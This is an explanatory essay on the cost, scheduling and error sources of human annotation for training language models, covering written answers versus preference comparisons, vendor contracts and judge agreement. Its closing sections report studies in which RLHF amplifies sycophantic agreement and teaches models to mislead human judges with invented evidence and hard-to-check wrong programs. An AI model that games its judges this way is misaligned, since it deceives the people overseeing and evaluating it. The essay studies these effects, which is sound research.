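The pairs average less than one bit each because some of them follow from others. An annotator who puts A above B and B above C has already placed A above C. Ranking is still efficient for the annotator, because reading is a large part of the work and the information per answer read rises with K, as the last column shows. However, nine answers are hard to keep in mind at once.

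Bits alone are a poor guide to value. With the timings from the book project, three comparisons give at most 2.6 bits in 5.4 minutes, or about half a bit per minute. A written summary of 200 bits gives about 31 bits per minute, some sixty times as much, yet the comparisons improved the model more per hour spent. More detailed judgements don't necessarily help either. A rating on a seven-point scale can carry 2.8 bits, but a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained to predict such ratings was about as accurate as one trained on plain choices.

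### Why fewer bits can teach more

Most of the bits in a written answer concern its wording. The model in the earlier example correctly attributes the sky's colour to scattering 70 percent of the time and wrongly attributes it to the sea the other 30 percent. Suppose it has 1,000 equally good and equally likely wordings for the correct explanation, and an annotator writes one of them. The model had given that wording a probability of 0.0007, so the record carries 10.5 bits. Only half a bit (−log₂ 0.7) separates scattering from the sea, and the other ten single out one wording from the thousand. The SFT loss trains the model on all 10.5 bits without distinguishing the explanation from its wording.

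An annotator can instead compare two answers from the model. In 42 percent of such pairs (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), one answer mentions scattering and the other the sea, and the annotator's choice gives up to one bit of information about that mistake. Averaged over all pairs, this comes to at most 0.42 bits, nearly as much as the written answer gives about the same mistake. In the book project, a comparison took less than a third of the time needed to write an answer.

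The balance depends on how good the model already is. The same calculation can be repeated for models that answer correctly more or less often, with 6.5 minutes per written answer and 1.8 per comparison:

| Correct answers before training | Useful bits per written answer | Useful bits per comparison, at most | Per hour of writing | Per hour of comparing, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.02 | 61 | 0.7 |
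| 30% | 1.74 | 0.42 | 16 | 14 |
| 70% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 4.7 | 14 |
| 95% | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 3.2 |

When only 1 percent of the model's answers are right, comparing teaches it almost nothing, which is why instruction data comes first. Once about a third are right, an hour of comparing teaches the model as much as an hour of writing, and after that it teaches more. An hour of either teaches less as mistakes become rare. This is a toy calculation with a single mistake and judges who never err, so the one-third figure shouldn't be taken literally. But the result matches the book project, where comparisons became more efficient only after the model had passed a certain standard.

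The calculation assumes that the pairs come from the model itself. Pairs from a system that never mentions the sea would carry no information about this mistake.

The calculation leaves out two advantages of comparisons. First, a reward model trained on them can score new answers without any more human work. Most of the reinforcement learning runs in the book project used 150,000 sampled summaries, and the reward model scored them all. Under plain SFT, written answers provide no such additional training signal. Second, people can often recognize a better answer than they can write, so comparisons can still improve a model after it has learned all it can from the annotators' own writing.

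### What the published prices cover

Prices should follow the hours, but researchers usually quote prices for other kinds of work. A common figure for a human preference label is $0.67, which Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* but did not pay. They multiplied Google Cloud's list price for classification work, about $0.11 per 50 words, by the 304 words in an average Reddit post with two candidate summaries. They say this estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and the higher price of experts.

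The usual range for a written example, $0.50 to $1.00, comes from *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021). The figures were provided by the creators of three datasets that test whether models can reason from one sentence to another. For each example, an annotator reads a short text and writes a sentence that follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. The price covers crowd workers writing and checking one sentence, in 2021 or earlier. It doesn't indicate what a page of careful explanation by a specialist would cost.

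Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, use these two figures as the costs of an SFT record and a preference record, and infer that an SFT record costs between one and two times as much as a preference record. Neither figure fits that use, and the ratio is also miscalculated, since $0.50 and $1.00 are 0.75 and 1.5 times $0.67. They had little other data to use because, as they note, the developers of leading models seldom disclose what they pay annotators.

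Other published prices vary with the length of the task and the number of people who do it. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports a price of ¥6.3 (roughly $0.90 at the time) per human-labelled pair. Three annotators judged each pair, so a single judgement cost ¥2.1. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports $0.083 per label for deciding whether a TikTok comment is hate speech, at a wage of £9 (about $12) an hour. If the whole sum went to wages, each label took about 25 seconds.

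Multiplying an hourly wage by the time each example takes gives a better estimate than any of these prices. At $12 an hour, a comparison in the book project would cost $0.36 and a written summary $1.30, while WebGPT's comparisons and demonstrations would cost $2 and $3. WebGPT's annotators usually had a degree and presumably earned more than $12 an hour. Specialist work takes longer and has a higher hourly wage. Suppose a chemist charges $100 an hour, needs an hour to write a worked solution and can compare two solutions in 20 minutes. A comparison then costs $33 and a written solution $100, which is a hundred times as much as the most expensive example in the 2021 range.

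### Why comparison data can still cost more

*Investigating Public Fine-Tuning Datasets* (Ma, Li and Shang, 2024) calls comparison data "more challenging and costly" to obtain than written answers. It describes the job as two steps, preparing the answers and then judging them. The claim is right if people write both answers. By the book project's timings, two written summaries and a comparison by a third person take 17 minutes, against 6.5 for one summary. But a model normally produces the answers, so preparing them takes almost no human time.

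WebGPT's annotators spent more than twice as long on comparisons as on demonstrations because they produced many more of them. They wrote 6,209 demonstrations at 15 minutes each and made 21,548 comparisons at 10 minutes each, which comes to about 1,550 hours of writing and 3,590 hours of comparing. The researchers set aside about 5,500 comparisons for evaluation, which they would have needed anyway. The 16,000 or so that trained the reward models still took about 2,670 hours.

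Repeated rounds of training increase the number of comparisons a team needs. In the main book project, Wu and colleagues collected comparisons on the outputs of the current best policy, trained a new reward model, ran reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle many times. At 1.8 minutes per comparison and 6.5 minutes per written answer, comparisons take more total time once a team collects more than 3.6 of them for every written answer. Suppose a team collects 10,000 written summaries once and 10,000 comparisons in each of five rounds. The writing takes 1,083 hours and the comparing 1,500. Older comparisons remain useful because the researchers trained each reward model on all their past data, but the newest policy still needs new ones.

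Working against a live model can also raise the price of each record. Of the three datasets behind the $0.50 to $1.00 range, the two in which annotators simply wrote sentences cost $0.50 and $0.64 per example. The third, which cost about $1.00, required sentences that a current model would get wrong, and not every attempt succeeded. Kiela and colleagues expected such costs to rise with each round as the models became harder to fool. The cost of comparisons may well rise too as models improve. When a model is poor, one of its two answers is often plainly worse, and annotators can see this at a glance. As its mistakes become rarer and subtler, they have to read more closely to find a difference.

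These figures exclude the engineers' work. To collect written answers, a team needs prompts, instructions and a way to check quality. To collect comparisons, it also has to keep a recent checkpoint running, sample from it at settings that make the two answers differ, and have the next checkpoint ready when the next round begins.

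## Why are deadlines tighter for preference data?

Deadlines are tighter for preference data because the team has to coordinate the annotators' schedule with model training. The annotators judge answers from a checkpoint that the team plans to replace within weeks, and they are available only in the weeks the team has reserved. If the new checkpoint is late, they spend those weeks judging answers from the old one. When people write the answers themselves, the team only has to schedule the annotators.

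### A six-week contract

Lambert describes such a purchase from start to finish. This is one practitioner's account of a small contract, which costs about $500,000 and lasts six weeks. He warns that larger contracts vary a great deal.

The team first needs a vendor. Vendors have too few annotators to meet demand, so they favour customers with big budgets and well-known names, and a newcomer may struggle to get data quickly. Lambert reports that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

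The team and the vendor then agree on instructions, a long document that sets priorities and covers awkward cases. The team also has to book annotators, weeks ahead if they need to judge mathematics or code, because vendors plan their workforce much as AI labs plan the use of their computing clusters. A team that wants to collect the data a month later often can't simply move the booking.

Next, the team puts a checkpoint online for the annotators. The team could sample and store answers to single questions in advance, but this doesn't work for conversations, because the annotator's next message depends on the answer they have just chosen. The model also has to respond quickly. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes one system from Anthropic's early data collection that usually generated 16 candidate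 answers for a reward model to choose from. Annotators said it was slow, and Anthropic raised their pay to compensate.

The labels arrive in weekly batches that grow over the course of the contract. In the first weeks, the team reads the labels, tries training on them and corrects the instructions. Teams throw out much of the first batches, according to *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course. They hope to see the model improve by week four or five. After the last batch arrives, they are no longer rushed and have plenty of time to experiment with the data.

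### When the checkpoint changes

The timeline below shows how the two calendars interact. The $500,000 and the six weeks come from Lambert, but the weekly split is made up. The team needs one week to train and test a new checkpoint.

| Week | Cost of labels | Answers come from | The team's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25,000 | Checkpoint A | Reads labels, corrects instructions |
| 2 | $50,000 | Checkpoint A | Checks that the corrections worked |
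| 3 | $75,000 | Checkpoint A | Trains and tests B on labels from weeks 1 and 2 |
| 4 | $100,000 | Checkpoint B | Compares B with A |
| 5 | $125,000 | Checkpoint B | Corrects instructions to target B's faults |
| 6 | $125,000 | Checkpoint B | Prepares the final training run |

The team starts serving checkpoint B at the beginning of week four, so all the labels from weeks one to three, worth $150,000, are judgements of A's answers. The labels from week three are the most awkward because they arrive too late to help train B and concern a model the team is about to retire. After week six, the team trains a final checkpoint, C, on everything it has collected. Users will get C, but no annotator has judged any of its answers.

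Old labels keep some value, but how much depends on the training method. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained each round's reward model on all the preference data it had by then, but used only the latest batches for DPO. This fits the earlier finding that a reward model can learn from answers the current policy wouldn't give, while DPO gains little from them.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chat model in commercial use, gives some evidence that new preference labels mainly help a reward model score new answers. Its developers retrain their reward model as data arrives. Each version did better than the previous one on the newly added batch, while results on older batches stayed about the same or improved slightly. So the older labels had not fully prepared the reward model for the new answers. The policy's changing answers may not be the only reason, because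 prompts and annotators can also change between batches.

A team can avoid most of this deadline pressure by planning a single round. It can freeze its SFT checkpoint, collect labels on that checkpoint's answers for six weeks or six months, and run DPO once at the end. The labels will still match the model when training starts. But people never judge the improved model, so the team can't correct any new faults that DPO introduced.

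### What a late or weak checkpoint costs

Suppose a fault in the training code keeps the team from serving B until week five. Annotators then judge A's answers in week four too, which raises spending on those answers from $150,000 to $250,000, half the contract. A two-week delay raises it to $375,000. The annotators may have worked carefully, but most of the answers they judged came from a model the team was trying to replace.

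Late training infrastructure also delays corrections. Suppose annotators read the instructions as favouring longer answers, and the team notices only when it trains on their choices and the model's answers become long and unfocused. The misunderstanding affects $25,000 worth of labels if the team discovers it after week one, and $250,000 worth if it discovers it after week four. Lambert warns that without a working training pipeline, the team takes a long time to learn what to tell the vendor to improve the labels.

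A checkpoint can also arrive on time but be bad. If B turns out in week four to be worse than A, the annotators still have two weeks and $250,000 of work left. The team can have them judge answers from B, have them go back to judging answers from A, or pay them to wait. Lambert describes this happening to teams collecting human preferences for the first time. Their evaluations show no clear gain, but they have to keep collecting labels on models they don't trust. He thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model, and treats this as a normal cost of the work.

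### Llama 2: one stop and fourteen batches

Meta bought both kinds of data for Llama 2, and the process is well documented. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe starting SFT with public instruction data, but finding that many of the datasets lacked variety and quality, particularly for dialogue. They set aside millions of these examples and used several thousand better ones from their own vendors, which notably improved the results. They stopped collecting once they had 27,540 written answers.

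They had checked 180 examples by hand, comparing the annotators' answers with samples from the SFT model. To their surprise, the model's answers were often competitive, so they decided to put more of the annotators' effort into preferences. A sample of 180 is small for a decision of this size, but the decision was easy to reverse. If they had stopped collecting written answers too early, they could have ordered more later, and the ones they already had would have been just as useful.

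The Llama 2 team couldn't pause preference collection as easily as instruction writing. Annotators wrote a prompt, then chose between answers from two variants of the model, in conversations that averaged 3.9 turns. The team collected the labels in 14 weekly batches, with 5,561 comparisons in the first and 249,356 in the last.

| Weekly batches | Comparisons | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 88,985 | 6% |
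| 5 to 8 | 286,744 | 20% |
| 9 to 11 | 400,832 | 28% |
| 12 to 14 | 641,530 | 45% |
| All | 1,418,091 | 100% |

Touvron and colleagues attribute the growth in batch size to hiring more annotators and to annotators getting faster with practice. The last three batches contained seven times as many comparisons as the first four, so a fault in a later checkpoint would have affected far more labels.

During this period, the researchers trained five models, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, or about one for every three batches. Before each round of training, they collected labels on answers from the latest models to keep the reward model accurate. They added PPO late in the project. On the largest model, it ran for 200 to 400 steps of about 330 seconds each, or 18 to 37 hours, so the computing for reinforcement learning fitted easily into a week. Each cycle also included training the reward models, sampling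 answers and testing the result.

The researchers trained their first reward models on public preference data while their own annotators were still working. This probably let them find bugs in their training code before the bugs could delay a paid batch.

One of the five models, RLHF-V3, was noticeably worse than earlier versions at writing poems that rhyme. The researchers had trained it only on answers sampled from RLHF-V2, and they fixed the problem in later versions by adding the best answers from all the earlier ones. In each new round of collection, they sampled answers from both the new model and the previous one, so they could tell from the annotators' ordinary choices whether the new model had got worse. This also limits the damage from a weak checkpoint, because some of the answers still come from a model the team trusts.

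The researchers asked annotators for simple prompts at first and harder ones as the models improved. Over the 14 batches, annotators also marked a much larger share of pairs as nearly equal. The instructions for batch 14 depend on what the models can do by then, so a team can't settle them before batch 1.

Preference data can be hard to schedule even if a comparison takes less of an annotator's time than a written answer. Touvron and colleagues praise reinforcement learning for its "cost and time effectiveness", but 14 weekly batches of preference data still take about three months, and the team has to keep up with them throughout.

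### How short the cycle can be

Anthropic's project had a shorter cycle and much less data. Bai and colleagues updated their models roughly once a week for about five weeks and collected 22,000 comparisons of their answers. Each time, they added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained a new reward model and policy, rather than continuing from the previous ones. They often kept several checkpoints online at once to compare them and make the answers more varied.

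They also tested whether the extra work was worthwhile by training two policies that differed only in their comparison data. The first used about 44,000 comparisons of answers from the initial model. The second used the same number, split equally between the initial model, the system that picked the best of several answers, and the weekly models. Annotators clearly preferred the second policy.

This is good evidence for collecting labels on better models as they become available. It is weaker evidence for doing so every week, because only a third of the mixed data came from the weekly models, and the comparison didn't include monthly updates. Bai and colleagues also suspect that their annotators improved during the project, which would favour the later data.

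*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an earlier attempt to keep the labels even fresher. Each label concerned an answer from a policy that had already learned from almost all the previous labels. Label collection, reward-model training and reinforcement learning ran at the same time, so a bug in any one of them broke the whole training run, and the researchers found it hard to debug one part at a time. Checking the annotators was also difficult, because by the time the system identified someone as careless, the reward model might already have trained on some of their labels.

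The fresh labels did seem to help. Annotators compared summaries from two models, one trained on 60,000 fresh labels and the other on 60,000 labels collected in advance. They preferred the first model's summaries 64 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 65 percent on news articles. But results varied a lot between runs, and the researchers still concluded that it was better to collect labels in batches, with training in between.

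Weekly batches are therefore already more relaxed than the original schedule, and they give a team several days to check labels and repair code. They are also consistent with Tang and colleagues' finding that slightly old pairs did no harm.

### Buying written answers

A team can order written answers before the model they will train exists. It needs prompts, instructions and writers, but no checkpoint or server. An editor can correct a flawed answer or send it back. A batch that arrives a month late is as useful as one that arrives on time, provided the model hasn't already been released. Lambert's team at Hugging Face commissioned the No Robots dataset from a vendor in this way.

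If a team stores both answers, a second annotator can also correct a wrong choice in preference data months later. But correcting the choice doesn't make the answers more like those the current model would give.

The deadline for preference data comes from the decision to use the current model's answers. Lambert's point about contrast doesn't explain it, since people could write both answers in a preference pair a year in advance.

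Writing answers isn't necessarily quicker than collecting preferences, however. If each of Meta's 27,540 answers had taken 15 minutes, as WebGPT's did, 40 annotators working 30 hours a week would have needed nearly six weeks, about as long as Lambert's whole preference contract. But the answers would be just as useful if the job took eight weeks.

Instruction data has deadlines too. A model due for release in June can't use answers that arrive in July. Preference collection can also impose a deadline, because the first answers that annotators compare normally come from an SFT checkpoint. If a team has booked annotators to start comparing answers on 1 March and the written answers for SFT arrive two weeks late, it must either start with a poorer model or leave the annotators idle. Anthropic avoided this dependency by skipping SFT on newly written answers and starting with a model trained to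 behave as if its prompt contained sample conversations.

Instruction data is sometimes part of the same cycle. For Llama 3, Meta collected new preference data and new SFT data in every round, and sampled some of the SFT answers from its latest models. Those answers couldn't be generated until the models were trained.

The answers that people still write may also be the hardest to schedule. According to the RLHF Book, models now write better SFT answers than most human writers can provide at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. These problems require specialists, and vendors already need weeks of notice for mathematics and coding. Lambert's description of buying instruction data as relaxed probably fits the general instruction sets of 2022 and 2023 better than the expert work that teams buy today.

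Demand for human comparisons remains strong. The RLHF Book reports that leading developers still see their human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies find that judgements by models work about as well. Companies also pay for comparisons to test their models. Lambert notes that Arena, which grew out of Chatbot Arena, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026, around eight months after it began selling these tests.

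## What errors do writers and judges make, especially in haste?

Time pressure on annotators is separate from a project's deadline. Even when a project is weeks ahead of schedule, low pay per item can force them to rush. A rushed writer writes less or copies someone else's text, but a rushed judge still produces a normal-looking record, because a click doesn't show how carefully the judge chose.

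### Writers and chatbots

A few people often write most of the answers a model imitates. Nakano and colleagues report that five of WebGPT's 56 contractors provided about half of the data. If one of those five always opens with a stiff phrase, the model learns that phrase during SFT.

Professional writers don't necessarily set a high standard either. Bai and colleagues hired some to write conversations with an ideal assistant, and crowdworkers preferred the model's answers to the writers' about 57 percent of the time. The researchers warn against reading much into this figure, partly because nobody was trying to make the model fail.

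Writers paid a fixed sum per answer have an incentive to submit the shortest or most formulaic answer that will pass inspection. By 2023 they could also have a chatbot write it. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarize scientific abstracts. Using keystroke data and a classifier that detects model-written text, the researchers estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers used a chatbot.

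*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a larger study, tested ways to stop workers from using chatbots on Prolific, a site for research participants. With no restrictions, an estimated 27.6 percent of summaries came from a chatbot. The estimate fell to 15.9 percent when the researchers asked workers directly not to use one and showed the abstract as an image. Asking workers afterwards was unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 whose work bore clear signs of a chatbot, such as an impossibly short completion time, admitted using one.

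The chatbot summaries kept 40 percent of each abstract's key terms, compared with 31 percent for summaries that the classifier judged human, but they were much more alike. A team that buys such text therefore doesn't get the human variety it paid for. The direct request also reduced the share of key terms among summaries judged human by 6.2 percent, perhaps because people who would have pasted in an answer now wrote a weaker one themselves. These figures date from the summer of 2023, newer measurements are hard to find, and the task suited chatbots unusually well.

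### How often judges agree

Projects usually check judges by giving two of them the same pair of responses and counting how often they make the same choice. Two judges choosing at random would agree half the time. For *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, four people judged each pair. For *Human or Synthetic* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues had two members of their team judge 50 pairs for each of two tasks.

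| Project | Who judged the same pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Annotators who produced the training data | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | Other annotators, who took no screening test | 77.3% |
| WebGPT | Annotators with each other | 73% |
| WebGPT | Annotators with researchers | 74% |
| Anthropic's 2022 assistant | Crowdworkers with researchers | about 63% |
| HREF | Annotators with each other, by type of task | 59.5% to 74.3% |
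| Human or Synthetic, helpfulness | Two researchers | 80% |
| Human or Synthetic, summaries | Two researchers | 60% |

These rates aren't strictly comparable. WebGPT's researchers, for example, counted half an agreement when one person called a tie and the other picked an answer. The last two figures come from only 50 pairs, so chance alone could move them by more than 10 points. Banerjee and colleagues cite Anthropic's 63 percent as agreement among annotators, although it measures agreement between crowdworkers and researchers.

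If every pair had one right answer and judges made independent mistakes, 72.6 percent agreement would mean that each judge was wrong about 16 percent of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. At 63 percent agreement, each would be wrong about a quarter of the time. But judges can also disagree because their tastes differ, or agree because they share a bias. For example, judges who all picked the longer answer would always agree. So although InstructGPT's unscreened annotators agreed more often than the screened ones, their choices weren't necessarily better.

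*JudgmentBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring accuracy, because its answers vary in quality by design. Annotators picked the better answer 66.9 percent of the time, and removing any one annotator barely changed the result. In some of the remaining cases, the intended difference in quality may not have been visible.

Judges don't always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs twice, three days apart. They picked the same answer 73.9 percent of the time when they had first called it much better, but only 58.6 percent of the time when they had called it slightly better. The paper therefore tests models only on the strong preferences.

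### What judges wrongly reward

Many mistakes are systematic. Lambert lists common biases in preference data: judges favour long answers, certain kinds of formatting and agreement with the user, and they give too much weight to how an answer begins. He considers the length and formatting biases easier to detect and correct than the others. Judges can see most of the features that trigger these biases without reading to the end, so haste could plausibly strengthen the biases.

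Judges also reward answers that merely look right. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but the crowdworkers often preferred answers with web addresses that didn't work, which they could have discovered in seconds by clicking on them.

An experiment in Wenbin Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) suggests that people often don't remember what they preferred. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it, and they failed to notice 91 percent of the time. One participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to Venus, but when shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, praised its accuracy. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that a choice was carefully considered, though the experiment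 doesn't prove that the original choices were careless, since the swap came after them.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that inconsistent annotators in two datasets of human feedback leaned in a particular direction. Removing these annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether an answer was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts.

### Is haste to blame?

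Few studies vary the time or pay per item and measure the effect on preference labels, so the evidence is mostly indirect. It doesn't support a simple rule that faster work is worse.

In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators compared 60 pairs of stories, and their median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The fastest annotator was trained in literary analysis and worked at a steady pace, and their ratings were not out of line with the others'. The time also depends on the type of question. JudgmentBench's annotators took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare two answers and 4.73 minutes to score answers against a list of criteria, but the comparisons identified the better answers more reliably.

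*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) follows three people who labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Their median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9. Most of the speed-up came early, while their agreement was stable. Agreement dropped most sharply later, after their speed had levelled off, and at about that point they also began giving the same label many times in a row. This pattern looks more like fatigue than haste. It fits earlier research summarized in *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025), which found that people who repeat one label tire and then mislabel the next item that differs. Shuffling the items is an easy precaution against this.

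The evidence on pay is mixed. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) describes an experiment in which 307 people labelled images for £4.50, some with a possible £3 bonus for accuracy. Clear rules and higher pay both improved performance. But *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) notes that earlier studies disagree on whether paying more than the minimum wage improves quality.

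Some projects give judges an incentive to rush. For *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025), judges had a two-minute limit and earned a fixed amount per pair. The researchers meant this payment to encourage thorough judgements, but it rewards judges for finishing early.

### Random errors in the two losses

SFT reproduces the mix of answers in its data, so if a fifth of the written answers are poor, a model that fits them perfectly gives poor answers a fifth of the time. A developer can reduce this share by sampling at a lower temperature. If good and poor answers differ in a single word, and the good word has probability 0.8 and the poor word 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, so the poor word appears about 6 percent of the time. This works only if most of the answers are good.

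Now suppose that 90 percent of careful judges would choose answer A over answer B, but a fifth of the labels get flipped at random. The share of labels favouring A becomes

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The reward model learns a weaker preference, but A still comes first. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds, which gives these figures:

| True preference for A | After flipping a fifth of labels | True score gap | Learned score gap |
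|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

The ranking of answers stays the same as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped. The clearest preferences shrink most, so the reward model becomes worse at telling a terrible answer from a mediocre one. Close preferences take many more labels to detect, because showing that 56 percent favour A takes nearly three times as many labels as showing that 60 percent do.

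Wu tested this on real reward models by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a share of Anthropic's preference pairs. With 10 percent of pairs swapped, accuracy on held-out pairs dropped by only 0.9 points. The average score gap was more sensitive. It halved with 16 percent of labels wrong for a small model and 33 percent for a larger one. A team that monitors only accuracy could miss a large loss of signal.

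Errors concentrated on close pairs did more damage. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest score gaps, almost none of the signal remained, while swapping the 30 percent with the largest gaps preserved most of it. The first result probably exaggerates the harm from human uncertainty, because Wu reversed every close pair, and a judge who guesses gets about half of them right.

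Even random errors can bias a reward model. As Wu swapped more labels, the correlation between the model's scores and answer length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped, when the labels contained no information.

### Why a shared bias is worse

Random errors partly cancel over thousands of pairs, but a bias shared by most judges does not. Suppose a user asks, "The sky is blue because it reflects the sea, isn't it?" and the reference model wrongly agrees 30 percent of the time. Suppose also that judges prefer an answer that agrees over one that corrects the user 55 percent of the time, because it sounds friendlier.

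The learned score gap is small, log(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20. But with β at 0.1, reweighting by exp(r/β) multiplies the odds of agreement by 7.4. The model now agrees 76 percent of the time, and with β at 0.05 it would agree 96 percent.

SFT on answers from writers with the same leaning would have taught the model to agree only 55 percent of the time, whereas optimizing against a reward can turn a slim majority into near certainty. This amplification helps when errors are random. In the earlier example, the learned gap of 1.05 still favours the better answer, and with β at 0.1, optimization multiplies that answer's odds by about 35,000.

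Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general rule for this. Let a be the reference model's probability of agreeing, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(r/β) over its agreeing and correcting answers. Optimization changes the probability of agreeing by

a(1 − a)(m₁ − m₀) / (a m₁ + (1 − a) m₀)

With a = 0.3, m₁ = 7.4 and m₀ = 1, this comes to 0.46, which is the rise from 30 to 76 percent. If the reference model never agrees with the mistake, a is zero and the increase is also zero.

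Even when judges prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs, training on their preferences can make a model agree less. Suppose judges favour the agreeing answer 55 to 45 in nine pairs out of ten, but favour the correction 95 to 5 in the tenth. The average log-odds for agreement is then −0.11, so mild optimization makes the model agree slightly less.

To see how common the problem is, the researchers collected questions in which the user states a false belief. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored the answers with public reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for 30 to 40 percent of the questions. As N grew, best-of-N sampling produced more agreement with the user on those questions and less on the others. The test confirms that optimization follows the reward model's bias. It doesn't establish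 that human judges caused that bias, because public reward models may also have learned from AI judgements.

### More approval without more correct answers

A model can also learn to exploit judges' inability to check its answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks. In the first, 35 judges read a question about a long passage and a model's argument for one of two answers, and had three minutes to choose the correct one. In the second, ten programming students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Each group judged answers to 250 questions from a model before and after PPO, without knowing which version wrote each one.

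For the reading task, the researchers trained against two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Their students usually checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests.

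| Task and reward | Change in approval, points | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely increased how often the models' answers were correct. In the first row, judges ended up doing worse than a coin toss. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less when defending a wrong answer. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. Training had rewarded programs for passing simple tests, which makes that last result less surprising.

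The judges put in at least as much effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes for both versions on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models misled judges far less.

Wen and colleagues never varied the time limit, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from haste. The limit was certainly tight, since the passages averaged 5,000 tokens, which would take about 21 minutes to read at the pace of the book-summary annotators. With that much time, the judges might have caught many of the errors. But rushed training labels can't explain the first row, because the people whose judgements trained that reward model had no time limit. The models were also small, with 7 billion parameters, and no one seems to have directly replicated the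 experiment with human judges.

### Remedies and their cost in time

Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, but the work takes longer. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very good conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour. Workers on MTurk produced data much faster and supplied about 80 percent of the total. *When Reviews Disagree* (2026) describes a project that paid hourly and also capped the working day at six hours to limit fatigue. Annotators took 30 to 40 minutes to compare two scientific reviews, so they could finish 9 to 12 pairs a day. A fixed price per task can also give annotators enough time if the price is generous. For *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), annotators earned $6.25 for 40 tweets, a job designed to take at most 15 minutes.

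Screening annotators takes little time if it tests only attention. HREF's candidates had to judge at least 9 out of 10 easy pairs correctly, and the researchers hired 16 of the 50 who took the test. If candidates spent three minutes per pair, as annotators later did on average, screening would have taken 25 hours in total, or about an hour and a half per person hired. But easy pairs won't show whether someone prefers long answers when the choice is close.

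Nakano and colleagues gave prospective annotators a paid trial of a few hours and checked the work by hand. They also judged about 100 comparisons themselves and had every annotator judge the same ones, which took each annotator almost 17 hours at ten minutes per comparison. Bai and colleagues used a quicker method, mostly spot-checking how well crowdworkers wrote, because they guessed that good writers are also good judges.

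How much time it takes to collect reasons depends on how judges give them. For *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people took just under a minute to make each choice and about five times as long to explain it aloud afterwards. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), judges marked the phrases they liked and disliked while comparing two answers. This took 455 seconds per pair, only 36 more than a plain choice, because they had to read the long answers carefully anyway. Marking phrases during the comparison also seems less likely to produce the invented explanations that Wu observed.

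Narrower questions can reduce disagreement. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports 61.65 percent agreement when crowdworkers gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.0 percent for helpfulness and 66.5 percent for safety, but each pair needed two judgements instead of one.

Having several judges compare each pair reduces random errors. If each judge is independently wrong 20 percent of the time, a majority of three is wrong 10.4 percent of the time, and a majority of five 5.8 percent. But using three or five judges takes three or five times as many hours, and majority voting makes a shared bias slightly worse. If each judge has a 55 percent chance of choosing the answer that agrees with the user, a majority of three will choose it 57.5 percent of the time.

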